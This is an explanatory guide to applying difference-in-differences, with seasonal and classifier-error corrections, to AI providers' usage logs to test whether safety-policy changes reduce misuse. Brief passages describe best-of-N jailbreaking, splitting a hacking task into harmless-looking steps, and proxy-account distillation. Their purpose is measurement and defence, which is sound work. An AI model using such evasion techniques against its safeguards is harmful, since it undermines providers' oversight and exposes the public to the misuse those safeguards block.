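# Using difference-in-differences with seasonal correction to measure whether a safety-policy change alters misuse of AI services

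## What the method compares, and why a before-and-after count is not enough

Difference-in-differences is a statistical method for estimating the effect of a policy when nobody ran an experiment. It compares two groups, one that the policy reached and one that it did not, before and after the policy began. The estimate is the first group's change minus the second group's change over the same time. Economists use it to study topics such as minimum wages and health insurance. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. They cite a count in which almost a quarter of the National Bureau of Economic Research's empirical working papers from 2018 mention it.

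The same method can help companies that run AI services tell whether a safety-policy change led people to misuse the service less, or more if the change loosened a rule. A safety-policy change is any dated change in what a service permits, blocks, warns about or enforces. For example, a company might start refusing a type of request, add a warning, suspend accounts sooner, or lift a restriction that blocked too much legitimate work. A convenient measure of misuse is the misuse rate, which is the number of conversations per 100,000 that meet a fixed written definition of misuse.

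The data come from the provider's usage logs. A log entry typically holds the time of a conversation or request, the account, the product, the model version, often a country, and the text for as long as the provider keeps it. Under some business customers' contracts, the provider stores no text. The provider's staff work with the logs under internal access rules and privacy promises, while outside researchers, regulators and journalists mostly see the totals that the provider chooses to publish. A study therefore usually comes from the provider or depends on its cooperation.

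### The two-by-two calculation

This example uses an invented provider and invented misuse rates. On 1 September 2026, the provider tightens a rule for its consumer accounts and leaves its business accounts under the old rule. Consumer accounts are the treated group, meaning the users subject to the policy change, and business accounts are the comparison group.

| Invented example: misuse per 100,000 conversations | July and August | September and October | Change |
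|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer accounts (new rule) | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| Business accounts (old rule) | 30 | 33 | +3 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −9 |

The before-and-after change for consumers is 44 − 50 = −6. This correctly describes the logs, but it measures the rule's effect only if the consumer rate would have stayed at 50 through September and October without the rule. There is little reason to believe that. Schools and universities go back in September in many countries. The provider may also have released a new model in the same weeks, or a news story may have prompted curious people to try forbidden requests.

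An influx of ordinary users can lower the misuse rate even if the amount of misuse doesn't change. In another invented case, with no rule change, a service has 500 misuse conversations among 1,000,000, a rate of 50 per 100,000. Ordinary use then grows by 25%, which raises the total to about 1,250,000. Misuse stays at 500 conversations, so the rate falls by a fifth, to about 40 per 100,000. A provider that happened to tighten a rule that month could in good faith report the drop as a success.

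The business accounts give some idea of what would have happened anyway, because they stayed under the old rule during the same autumn. Their rate rose by 3, and subtracting that rise from the consumer change gives −6 − 3 = −9. The claim is that the consumer rate would also have risen by 3 without the new rule, to 53, and that the rule is the reason it was 44 instead. The estimate depends as much on the comparison group as on the treated one. If the business rate had fallen from 30 to 24, the same consumer figures would have given an estimate of zero.

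Treating −6 as the effect of the policy change assumes that nothing else affected the result. The −9 estimate allows for other influences, provided that they moved both groups by the same number of points. That is a weaker assumption and usually a more believable one, but it is still an assumption about how two months would have gone without the policy change.

### Cholera and minimum wages

Physicians made this kind of comparison long before economists did. The earliest uses Baker and colleagues know of are by Ignaz Semmelweis, in the 1840s, and the London doctor John Snow, who published his in 1855. Snow believed that cholera spread through dirty drinking water. During the 1849 epidemic, two companies supplied south London with water from the polluted lower Thames. The Lambeth company moved its source upstream in 1852, but the other, Southwark and Vauxhall, was still supplying dirty water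 when cholera returned in 1854.

Coleman (2022), in *Methodology of Economics*, converts Snow's subdistrict death counts to rates, which Snow did not do. In the 12 subdistricts that only Southwark and Vauxhall supplied, cholera deaths rose from 134.9 to 146.6 per 10,000 people. In the 16 that both companies supplied, they fell from 130.1 to 84.9. The difference-in-differences is −45.2 − 11.7, or about 57 fewer deaths per 10,000. This is the effect of a partial switch, because many households in the mixed subdistricts still drank the old water. Coleman finds the overall result only marginally statistically significant. The effect is much clearer in the four subdistricts where Lambeth water was most common, where the death rate fell from 138.8 to 47.2.

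The best-known modern example is a 1993 study of minimum wages by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. New Jersey had raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania had not, so they compared the change in fast-food employment in the two states. Their work challenged the traditional view that higher wages reduce employment. *Difference-in-Differences*, an online textbook chapter on the design, adds the condition that the law must not lead restaurants to move across the state border. A similar condition applies to AI services, where users can switch accounts far more easily than a restaurant can move to another state.

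### What has to be true for the answer to be right

Economists state the logic in terms of potential outcomes, the outcomes the same unit would have with and without the policy. A unit might be an account, a region or a whole product. Let Y₂(1) be a unit's misuse rate in the second period (September and October) if the new rule applies to it from 1 September, and Y₂(0) its rate in that period if the old rule stays. Y₁(1) and Y₁(0) are the corresponding pair for July and August. D = 1 marks the treated group, D = 0 marks the comparison group, and E stands for an average. Only one outcome in each pair occurs, so the logs contain the consumers' Y₂(1) but cannot contain their Y₂(0).

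The target of the calculation is the average effect on the treated, which is how much the rule changed the misuse rate among the users it reached:

E[Y₂(1) − Y₂(0) | D = 1]

This does not estimate what the rule would have done to business accounts. It also does not specify what the average is taken over. Baker and colleagues show why this matters with a study of deaths after some US states expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. California was 4.5% of the states that expanded in 2014 but had 27.7% of their adults, so an average over states and an average over people measure different things. Similarly, in a misuse rate per 100,000 conversations, an account with 1,000 conversations counts a hundred times as much as an account with ten, so estimating the rule's effect on the typical account requires a different average.

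Three assumptions connect this target to the four numbers in the table. Parallel trends is the central one. It holds that, without the policy change, the average outcome in both groups would have changed by the same amount:

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0]

The two groups may start at different levels, as consumers and businesses do here. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) explain in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that a policy may even be applied to one group because of its level, as long as the choice is unrelated to where that group was heading. If the invented provider chose consumer accounts because their misuse rate had long been higher, the parallel-trends assumption can still hold. If it acted because consumer misuse had risen sharply in August, the rate might well have fallen without the rule, and the calculation would wrongly attribute that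 fall to the rule. The assumption also fails if a calendar pattern is stronger in one group than in the other, which is known as differential seasonality. Data from earlier months can make parallel trends more or less believable but cannot prove them.

No anticipation means that the policy change has no effect before it starts:

Y₁(1) = Y₁(0) for every treated unit

Suppose the provider announces the rule in early August and some of the worst users leave at once. The July and August figure of 50 is then already too low, and the estimate understates the rule's effect. Baker and colleagues date the policy from its announcement whenever the announcement itself changed behaviour. Comparison users may also react to a rule that never applies to them. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) excludes this case by assumption, but it is plausible here.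 A business customer might read about the consumer rule, expect the same treatment, curb misuse in August and return to its old habits in October. The policy would then have caused part of the business rise from 30 to 33, and the estimate of −9 would overstate the rule's effect.

The remaining assumption, called no spillover, is that the policy change does not affect the comparison group. *A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026) states it more generally, saying that treating one unit does not affect the potential outcomes of any other. Roth and colleagues give it no separate equation because the notation already includes it. Writing an account's outcome as Y₂(0) or Y₂(1) assumes that the outcome does not depend on whether the rule applies to other accounts. If people blocked by the new rule open business accounts and continue misusing the service, the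 rule raises the misuse rate among business accounts, and the calculation wrongly assumes that consumer accounts would have had the same rise without the rule.

With the assumptions in place, the derivation is short. The missing number is the consumers' average rate in September and October under the old rule. Rearranging the parallel trends equation gives it as their earlier rate plus the comparison group's change:

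E[Y₂(0) | D = 1] = E[Y₁(0) | D = 1] + E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0]

The first term on the right equals the logged figure of 50 if there is no anticipation, and the second equals the logged business change, 33 − 30 = 3, if there is no spillover. The missing number is then 50 + 3 = 53, and the effect is 44 − 53 = −9.

The change in the gap between the groups gives the same answer. Consumers were 20 points above businesses before the rule and 11 points above afterwards, and 11 − 20 is again −9. Parallel trends is then the assumption that the gap would have stayed at 20 without the rule. Unmeasured differences between consumers and businesses, in age, purpose or skill, can be any size as long as their combined effect on the rate stays constant. *A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* uses the term equi-confounding for this.

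Researchers disagree about how much trust such an assumption deserves. Baker and colleagues describe difference-in-differences as arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design. Renson and Westreich (2025), in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, object to the term "quasi-experimental", which suggests something close to a real experiment. They argue that a study deserves extra credibility when its assumptions are uncontroversial, as they are when a lottery decides who gets the treatment. The assumptions of difference-in-differences can't be verified and don't refer to how anyone came to receive the treatment. If the treatment had been as good as random, simply comparing the two groups afterwards would be enough. The objection applies fully to safety rules, since a provider chooses which accounts to restrict for its own reasons. Any study of the rule should state those reasons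 and argue why they would not themselves have changed the gap between the groups.

### Points or proportions

Renson and Westreich also point out that whether parallel trends holds depends on whether changes are measured in points or in proportions. The table is based on equal changes in points, so because the business rate rose by 3, the consumer rate would also have risen by 3. We could just as well assume equal proportional changes. The business rate rose by 10%, so the consumer rate would have risen from 50 to 55, and the estimated effect becomes 44 − 55 = −11. Each calculation is valid under its own assumption, but if one assumption is true, the other is usually false. They add that there is typically no logical reason to prefer one scale.

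Growth in ordinary use can be a reason to compare misuse rates in proportions rather than points. Suppose that at the invented provider ordinary use grows by 25% in both groups, the number of misuse conversations stays the same in both, and the new rule has no effect. The consumer rate falls from 50 to 40 and the business rate from 30 to 24. In points, the difference-in-differences is −10 + 6 = −4, which falsely indicates a benefit. In proportions, both rates fall by a fifth, so the estimate is correctly zero. An analyst who expects the whole service to grow has good reason to compare proportions, or at least to report both results.

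The proportional version also fails when the groups grow at different speeds. If only consumer use grows by 25%, the business rate stays at 30, and either calculation gives a 10-point drop even though the rule had no effect. The provider could catch this mistake by checking the number of misuse conversations, which it already needs to calculate the rate, because in this case that number has not changed in either group.

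## Defining and measuring misuse in the logs

In the invented example, the consumer misuse rate was 50 per 100,000 conversations before the new rule and 44 afterwards. To produce these figures, a provider has to write down what counts as misuse and then find it among far more conversations than people could read. A mistake in either step can look like an effect of the policy change.

### Requests, answers, accounts and enforcement

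A company that reports a fall in misuse may be describing any of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Question it answers | Likely result of a rule that only blocks answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Do people try less often? | Little change, or a rise if people rephrase and retry |
| Harmful answers given | Does the service give less harmful help? | A fall |
| Accounts that misuse | Do fewer users misuse the service? | Little change at first |
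| Enforcement actions | How often does the provider warn, suspend or ban? | A change in either direction |

In another invented case, 50 conversations in every 100,000 contain a request for working malware, and the model helps in 20 of them. After the provider adds a filter, the model helps in only 5. Harmful answers have fallen by three quarters, but requests are still at 50 because the same people keep asking. An analyst who counted only requests would conclude that the filter did nothing, while counting only harmful answers would not show whether anyone had stopped asking.

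The invented provider counts a conversation as misuse if the user asks for prohibited help, whether or not the model gives it. The estimate of −9 therefore measures the change in how often people ask for such help.

The definition of misuse has to stay the same throughout the study even though the policy changes. If the provider prohibits a new kind of request on 1 September and counts whatever breaks the current policy, the measured rate will rise simply because the definition is wider. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views going to violating content. Pinterest labels each day's content under the policy in effect that day, which suits daily monitoring, and periodically relabels older content to keep periods comparable.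 Measuring the effect of a policy change requires the relabelled figures.

Counting conversations can also overstate or understate misuse when someone spreads it over many of them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of versions of a prompt until one gets past the safeguards. This can add hundreds of conversations to the count, while an attacker who splits a hacking operation into steps that each look harmless may add none. Reporting the number of misusing accounts as well helps, provided reviewers judge each account's conversations together.

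### Why ban counts are not misuse rates

Outsiders mostly see enforcement actions, because companies publish them. Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, more than 16 times as many. These figures come from the August 2025 and July 2026 updates to its Transparency Hub, a set of public pages about its safety work. The February 2025 and January 2026 updates give the figures for the other half-years.

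| Anthropic's figures | Jul–Dec 2024 | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.1 million | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Policies named | Usage Policy | Usage Policy | Usage Policy, terms of service, Supported Region Policy | Usage Policy, terms of service, Supported Region Policy |

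The count fell by 37% before it rose, and the wording also changed. Both 2025 updates describe action against a user who "has violated our Usage Policy". Since January 2026 the sentence has referred to "our policies", including the consumer and commercial terms of service and the Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use the service. Someone who breaks the region policy may be using the service for something harmless, such as help with homework.

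However, the new wording can't explain most of the increase, because the count rose almost eightfold between the last two half-years, which have the same wording. Misuse may have increased, but more users, better detection or quicker bans would also raise the count, and the updates don't break it down by policy or give the total number of accounts. A single operator can also account for many bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a proxy network (a business that resells access to people who can't get it directly) with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

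The kinds of bans Anthropic issued may also have changed. The number of bans it overturned was about 3% of the number of appeals it received in the second half of 2025, and almost 11% in the first half of 2026. Perhaps the newer bans included more mistakes, although these figures cover only people who appealed.

Anthropic's child-safety figures have a similar problem. They rose from 613 in the first half of 2025 to 15,079 a year later, but the unit changed from pieces of content to reports. Anthropic had also added classifiers that recognise new abuse images, whereas before it only matched uploads against known ones. Matching still produced 12,614 of the 2026 reports, so the new classifiers explain only a small part of the rise.

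Bans are an especially poor measure of misuse in a study of stricter enforcement. If the new rule is to ban accounts sooner, a rise in bans shows that the provider carried out the policy, but not whether misuse changed.

### OpenAI's 65 to 80% reduction

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, after an update to ChatGPT's default model, responses in conversations related to mental health fell short of OpenAI's desired behaviour 65 to 80% less often. This figure measures the model's answers rather than misuse by the users, most of whom were in distress. It belongs with harmful answers in the table of outcomes above.

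OpenAI defined desired behaviour in detailed written guides. It then used real conversations to compare its new model with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August 2025. It estimated that the new model reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65% in challenging conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, 65% in those about self-harm and suicide, and about 80% in those about emotional reliance on AI.

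This before-and-after comparison has no comparison group. OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks. The announcement does not separate the effects of these measures from the effect of the model update, or from any change in what users were writing about.

OpenAI also tested the models on conversations selected for difficulty. In the mental-health test, compliant responses rose from 27% to 92%, so non-compliant responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The reduction in production traffic was 65%. OpenAI warns that error rates in these tests do not represent ordinary use. A provider that quotes a percentage reduction should say which conversations the figure comes from.

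The relevant conversations are also rare. The announcement reports that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 50 per 100,000, the same as the invented consumer misuse rate. OpenAI says that at such low rates, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly, and that its future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

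### How classifier errors change the estimate

Providers usually search for misuse with a classifier, a program that labels each conversation as misuse or not. Often it is itself a language model with written instructions. Its sensitivity is the share of real misuse that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of innocent conversations that it flags by mistake. Together they determine the rate that the provider observes:

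observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Dobi and colleagues use this formula for Pinterest, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

Suppose that the true rate of misuse is 50 per 100,000 conversations, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 40 of the 50 real cases and about 100 of the 99,950 innocent conversations. The observed rate is therefore about 140 per 100,000, and most of the flagged conversations are innocent.

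If the error rates are the same in both groups and both periods, the damage to difference-in-differences is modest.

| Invented example: misuse per 100,000 conversations | July and August | September and October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer accounts, true | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| Consumer accounts, observed | 140.0 | 135.2 | −4.8 |
| Business accounts, true | 30 | 33 | +3 |
| Business accounts, observed | 124.0 | 126.4 | +2.4 |
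| Difference-in-differences, true | | | −9 |
| Difference-in-differences, observed | | | −7.2 |

The false positives add about 100 to each of the four observed rates, so they cancel out in the subtraction. The resulting estimate is the true effect multiplied by 0.799, which is the sensitivity (0.8) minus the false-positive rate (0.001), so the analyst would understate the effect by about a fifth.

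False positives distort proportional comparisons much more. In true rates, the consumer figure is 44, which is 20% below the 55 predicted from business growth. In observed rates, the consumer figure falls by 3.4% and the business figure rises by 1.9%, so the apparent reduction is only about 5%. An analyst who prefers proportions because ordinary use is growing must first remove the false positives.

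If the classifier's error rate changes in only one group, the calculation can show an effect even when misuse has not changed. Suppose the new rule does not alter misuse, but the false-positive rate among consumers drops from 0.1% to 0.09% on 1 September. The classifier then flags about 10 fewer innocent conversations per 100,000, so the calculation gives a fall of 10, which is larger than the real effect in the example.

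Such a drop is plausible. The classifier may take the model's replies into account, and the new rule may make those replies more cautious. Returning students may bring more homework questions, which the classifier rarely flags wrongly. Dobi and colleagues find that false positives at Pinterest are typically borderline material, close to what the policy prohibits. If the same is true of an AI service, a stricter rule could discourage borderline but permitted requests. That would reduce false positives in the treated group alone, without changing misuse as the provider defined it.

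The classifier's sensitivity can change too. If consumers learn to disguise their requests and the classifier catches 70% of them instead of 80%, the 44 real cases yield about 31 flags instead of 35. The rule would then seem about 4 points more effective than it was.

### Correcting for the errors

The provider should run one classifier, with the same model version, instructions and threshold, over the conversations from every group and period. Flags recorded at the time are a poor substitute because they come from whatever detection system was running that week, and a provider that tightens a rule may well update its detection too. Dobi and colleagues keep their labelling model separate from the models that enforce Pinterest's rules and fix its version where possible. In a study of requests, showing the classifier only the user's messages also helps.

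A frozen classifier can still make more errors in one period than in another, because what people write changes. The provider therefore needs human-labelled samples from every group in every period, or four samples in the invented example. Reviewers should not know whether a conversation comes from before or after the policy change.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows the danger of using one labelled sample to correct results for different groups. Fiedler had language models grade two other models' answers to exam questions, then corrected the grades using error rates from human-labelled data. A standard measure of a grader's quality is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's. When Fiedler used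 the same error rates for both models, one estimated difference was confidently negative although the true difference was positive. Correcting the misuse rate for consumer accounts with error rates measured on business accounts carries the same risk.

Misuse is rare. At a rate of 50 per 100,000 conversations, a simple random sample of 10,000 would contain only about five cases. Reviewers can oversample conversations that a classifier flags as likely misuse, as long as every conversation has a known chance of selection and the analysis weights each one by the inverse of that chance. With this method, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations as in random samples of the same size. Unflagged conversations still need some chance of selection, because otherwise the sample will contain none of the misuse that the classifier missed.

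Human labels also contain errors. The clinicians in OpenAI's study agreed only 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Pinterest checks its classifier against the majority view of three reviewers.

There are several ways to combine the classifier's labels with the human ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from a 1978 article on medical screening tests, rearranges the error formula:

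true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, (140 − 100) / 0.799 gives 50 again. But the result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If reviewers estimate it at 0.11% instead of 0.10%, the corrected rate is about 37, an error larger than the effect the study is meant to detect.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a variance formula that multiplies the uncertainty in the false-positive rate by (1 − true rate)² and the uncertainty in the sensitivity by (true rate)². At a true rate of 50 per 100,000, the first multiplier is almost 1 and the second is 0.00000025. Human labels are therefore far more useful for measuring the false-positive rate than the sensitivity. With plain random sampling, reviewers would need to label about 100,000 innocent conversations to estimate a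 false-positive rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points.

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the classifier to adjust them. Fiedler gives the formula for a version called PPI++:

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (classifier's rate in all logs − classifier's rate in the sample)

Suppose reviewers find 52 cases per 100,000 in a random sample of the invented consumer conversations. The classifier flags 145 per 100,000 in the sample but 140 in the full logs, so the sample probably contains slightly too much misuse. With λ = 0.3, the estimate is 52 + 0.3 × (140 − 145) = 50.5. The analyst chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and the best value for this classifier is close to 0.3. The adjustment removes only about 23% of the variance of an estimate based on human labels alone, because the classifier raises so many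 false flags.

Design-based supervised learning makes a similar correction for each conversation. If nobody reviewed the conversation, it keeps the classifier's label of 1 for misuse or 0 for innocent. If somebody did, it gets an adjusted label:

adjusted label = classifier's label + (human label − classifier's label) / chance of selection

Suppose that reviewers check one flagged conversation in ten, and that one of those they check is a false alarm. Its adjusted label is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9. Nine similar false alarms that nobody checked keep the label 1, so the ten labels add up to zero, which is the true number of misuse cases among them. The analyst can then use the adjusted labels in the difference-in-differences calculation as if they were true ones. This works on average even with a poor classifier, because the provider set the chances of selection. However, the adjustment adds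 noise, because a case of misuse that the classifier missed and that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection gets an adjusted label of 1,000 if reviewers check it.

Researchers disagree about which correction is safest. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because alternatives such as prediction-powered inference (PPI) can be biased when the labelled sample has a different mix of cases from the full data. Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased then if the classifier's error rates stay the same. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ with separate human labels for each model was more dependable, and Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates was sometimes worse than no correction.

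For usage logs, the choice depends largely on which conversations reviewers can still read. If they can sample at random from every group and period, prediction-powered inference or design-based supervised learning is the better choice, because the sample has the right mix of conversations by design. If the text from an earlier period is gone, the provider can only use Rogan–Gladen with error rates measured in another period, and nobody can check whether those rates were right for the earlier one.

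### What the logs leave out

Providers delete much of the text that these methods need. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company normally deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days from its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers consumer accounts, where the company removes a chat from its storage within 30 days of the user deleting it. In both cases, Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. Google's limit is 90 days in the study of search warnings discussed later.

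Old logs therefore contain too large a share of flagged conversations. Suppose that by November, half of the invented provider's unflagged consumer conversations from July are gone, but all the flagged ones remain. For every 100,000 original conversations, about 50,070 survive. They include the 40 real cases of misuse that the classifier flagged and 5 of the 10 that it missed, so the measured rate is about 90 per 100,000 instead of 50. If these logs were compared with complete logs from October, misuse would appear to have fallen sharply.

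The provider can prevent this by running the classifier on a random sample before deletion and keeping the results, along with the total number of conversations. A seasonal correction that uses the previous year depends on the provider having kept these records that year.

Under business contracts known as zero data retention, the provider stores no text. Anthropic's *API and data retention* notes an exception for flagged content, which the company may keep for up to two years. The logs can therefore contain flagged conversations but lack the unflagged ones needed to calculate a rate. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company handles the data under its own retention rules.

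These arrangements changed several times in 2026. From 9 June, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for customers who otherwise had zero retention. The company wanted stored data because sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic then promised eligible customers zero retention on two of those models until a new monitoring system was ready.

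The new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that customers keep the conversations in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems look for patterns of misuse. The alerts contain no prompts or responses, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud company cannot review the conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system in which OpenAI learns only an alert's category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more.

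A provider can count such alerts, but its own reviewers can't check them, so human-labelled samples would have to come from the customers. If business accounts are the comparison group, their measured misuse rate could also move because a few large customers changed their storage settings, and with them which conversations are available that month. It would be safer to include only customers whose logs remained readable throughout the study, and then to argue that without the policy change their misuse rate would have moved in parallel with the consumer rate.

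Refusals also change what the logs record. A user may begin with a vague question and reveal a harmful purpose only in the third message. If the new rule makes the model refuse the first message, the conversation may end before it contains anything a reviewer would call misuse. The measured misuse rate then falls even though the user's intent is the same. Other users rephrase the request in a new conversation. Ten people who each used to get an answer in one conversation might now try four times each, which raises the number of harmful requests from 10 to 40. Counting misusing accounts per week limits the effect of repeated attempts. Judging only the first message of every conversation, in all periods, deals with conversations that end early, but it misses misuse that appears later.

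Banned users may also return under new accounts. Anthropic describes this among companies that secretly collect Claude's answers to train their own models, where a new account replaces each one it bans. If an analyst follows a fixed list of accounts from before the policy change, a banned user's misuse will seem to have ended because the replacement account is not on the list. A misuse rate for the whole group, with new accounts included, will still count the replacement's conversations if the user stays in the same group. Counting accounts overstates the number of people involved, since one person who goes through five accounts is counted five times. Payment details or device records can link some of these accounts if the provider's privacy rules allow it, but a proxy network with thousands of accounts has a strong incentive to hide such links.

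## Choosing the policy change and the comparison group

The invented provider changed one rule on one day, for consumer accounts only. Few real safety-policy changes are that clean, and difference-in-differences can't measure the effects of some of them. An analyst can often identify these before opening the logs by finding out when the change took effect, whom it affected, what else happened at the time and who knew about the change beforehand.

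### What makes a change measurable

The study needs the date the service's behavior changed, which may not be the date of the announcement. On 14 January 2026, the social media platform X announced that it had stopped its chatbot, Grok, from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The Washington Times (2026) noted the next day that, according to several reports, the block was not yet working. A provider can look up the date of the change in its deployment records. Outsiders would have to send the service the same test requests every day to detect the change.

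The records should also show which users the change applied to. Providers often try a new safeguard on some users before giving it to everyone. If the logs identify those users, the analyst can count them as treated from the first day of the trial. If not, the analyst has to leave out the trial weeks, because they belong to neither the pre-change nor the post-change period.

AI companies often change several things at once. On 1 September 2026, which happens to be the date of the invented rule, Anthropic made its model Claude Fable 5.1 generally available. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), it also cut the price of reusing information the model has already processed by 75% and introduced safeguards for business customers. If misuse fell that month, the cause could be the safeguards, a model that refuses different requests, or new customers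 attracted by the lower price. A comparison group helps only if it got the same model and prices without the new safeguards, and reacted to the model and prices in the same way as the treated group.

Advance notice causes a different problem. Suppose another invented service announces a block two weeks ahead. Its misuse rate is normally 40 per 100,000 conversations, but people hurry to make their requests before the block starts, and the rate rises to 60 for those two weeks. Once the block starts, the rate falls to 35. An analyst who uses the eight weeks before the block as the before period gets an average of 45, so the block seems to have cut misuse by 10. If the analyst excludes the two weeks of notice, the cut is 5. The rush may also leave people with less to ask for just after the block starts, in which case the analyst should exclude those weeks too.

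### Rules adopted at a peak

Providers tend to tighten rules when misuse is unusually high. Some of that height is usually chance or a passing event, so the next figure is likely to be closer to the average whatever the provider does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the long-run average is stable, a simple formula predicts the size of the fall:

expected rate next month = average + r × (rate this month − average)

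Here r is the correlation between one month's rate and the next. Suppose a group's rate averages 50 per 100,000, reaches 70 in one month, and has an r of 0.4. Its expected rate for the next month is 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 58. If the provider introduces a useless rule at the peak, the rate is still expected to fall by 12. A comparison group at its usual level isn't expected to fall, so the expected difference-in-differences estimate of the rule's effect is the full drop of 12.

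One remedy is to leave out the peak and use a longer, earlier period as the baseline. This works if the peak was temporary. But if misuse had risen to 70 permanently, perhaps because someone published a reliable way around the safeguards, then the fall to 58 is a real effect of the rule. An analyst who left out the peak would compare 58 with the old average of 50 and wrongly report that the rule increased misuse by 8. The four numbers in a two-by-two table aren't enough to tell whether the rise was temporary, so the provider should find out why misuse rose and report the estimate with and without the peak.

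The groups need similar histories over many months, because a match in only the last month before the rule can mislead. Suppose the comparison group also stood at 70 that month, but its average is 30. The same formula predicts that it will fall by 24, to 46. That is 12 more than the fall in the group under the rule, so the useless rule would seem to have raised misuse by 12.

### Other countries, and the petition-site study

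An ideal comparison group would use the same model on the same days, gain the same kinds of new users, follow the same calendar and stay under the old rule. Users in other countries are a good candidate when a provider changes a rule in only some places, such as when a new law requires it. They use the same product, and a legal deadline is less likely than a company's own decision to coincide with a spike in misuse. However, countries differ in school terms, holidays and news, and a classifier may make more mistakes in one language than in another.

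Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, studied the country-by-country rollout of an AI tool on Change.org, a site where people write and sign petitions. The tool, which drafts a petition from a short description, was a new feature rather than a safety rule, but the study design is the same. The United States, Britain and Canada had full access from 2 October 2023, and Australia, the comparison group, got it about eleven weeks later.

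The researchers confirmed the launch dates with Change.org staff. They left out the 26 weeks before the full launch, when the company was testing the tool on an unknown share of users and experimenting with its instructions. Access to the tool lengthened the median petition by about 54 words, from 110, relative to the change in Australia (95% confidence interval 47 to 60). Access didn't clearly help petitions succeed. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3.

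New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their petitions had followed different trends before the launch, so Corpus and colleagues used only Australia in the main analysis. Relying on one country is risky because events there can bias the estimate. Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, twelve days after the launch. If the referendum changed what Australians wrote, that change would appear in the estimate, with its sign reversed, as an effect of the tool. A supplementary analysis that combined Australia with New Zealand and India gave consistent results, which reduces this concern somewhat.

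A comparison group can also suit one outcome but not another. Before the launch, the number of people writing petitions had followed different trends in Australia and the other countries, so Corpus and colleagues did not use difference-in-differences for that outcome. They instead forecast the number from earlier data and found no clear effect. An AI provider should likewise check separately whether the comparison group suits the misuse rate and the number of misusing accounts.

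The same study contains an example of regression to the mean. Second petitions tended to do worse than first ones in every group, which the researchers attribute to this effect. Among people who wrote one petition before they had the tool and another afterwards, the share of petitions with a comment within 30 days fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. Their odds of a comment fell by about 25%, compared with about 34% among writers who had the tool for both petitions. The fall among writers who gained access is therefore weak evidence that the tool did harm.

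### Account types, products and age bands

Comparing account types within one country avoids differences in language and national news. Providers often have separate terms for consumers and businesses, so a rule may apply to only one of these groups, as it does in the invented example. But the return to school probably changes consumer use more than business use, which weakens the comparison. Free and paying consumers use the service for more similar purposes, but people who misuse it may avoid paying with a card in their own name.

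A rule may also cover only one of a company's products, such as a chat app or an API. The two can run the same model and get the same publicity. But API developers make different kinds of requests than chat users do, and an update to the app can suddenly change its traffic. Where both products offer the same function, blocked users may move to the one without the rule.

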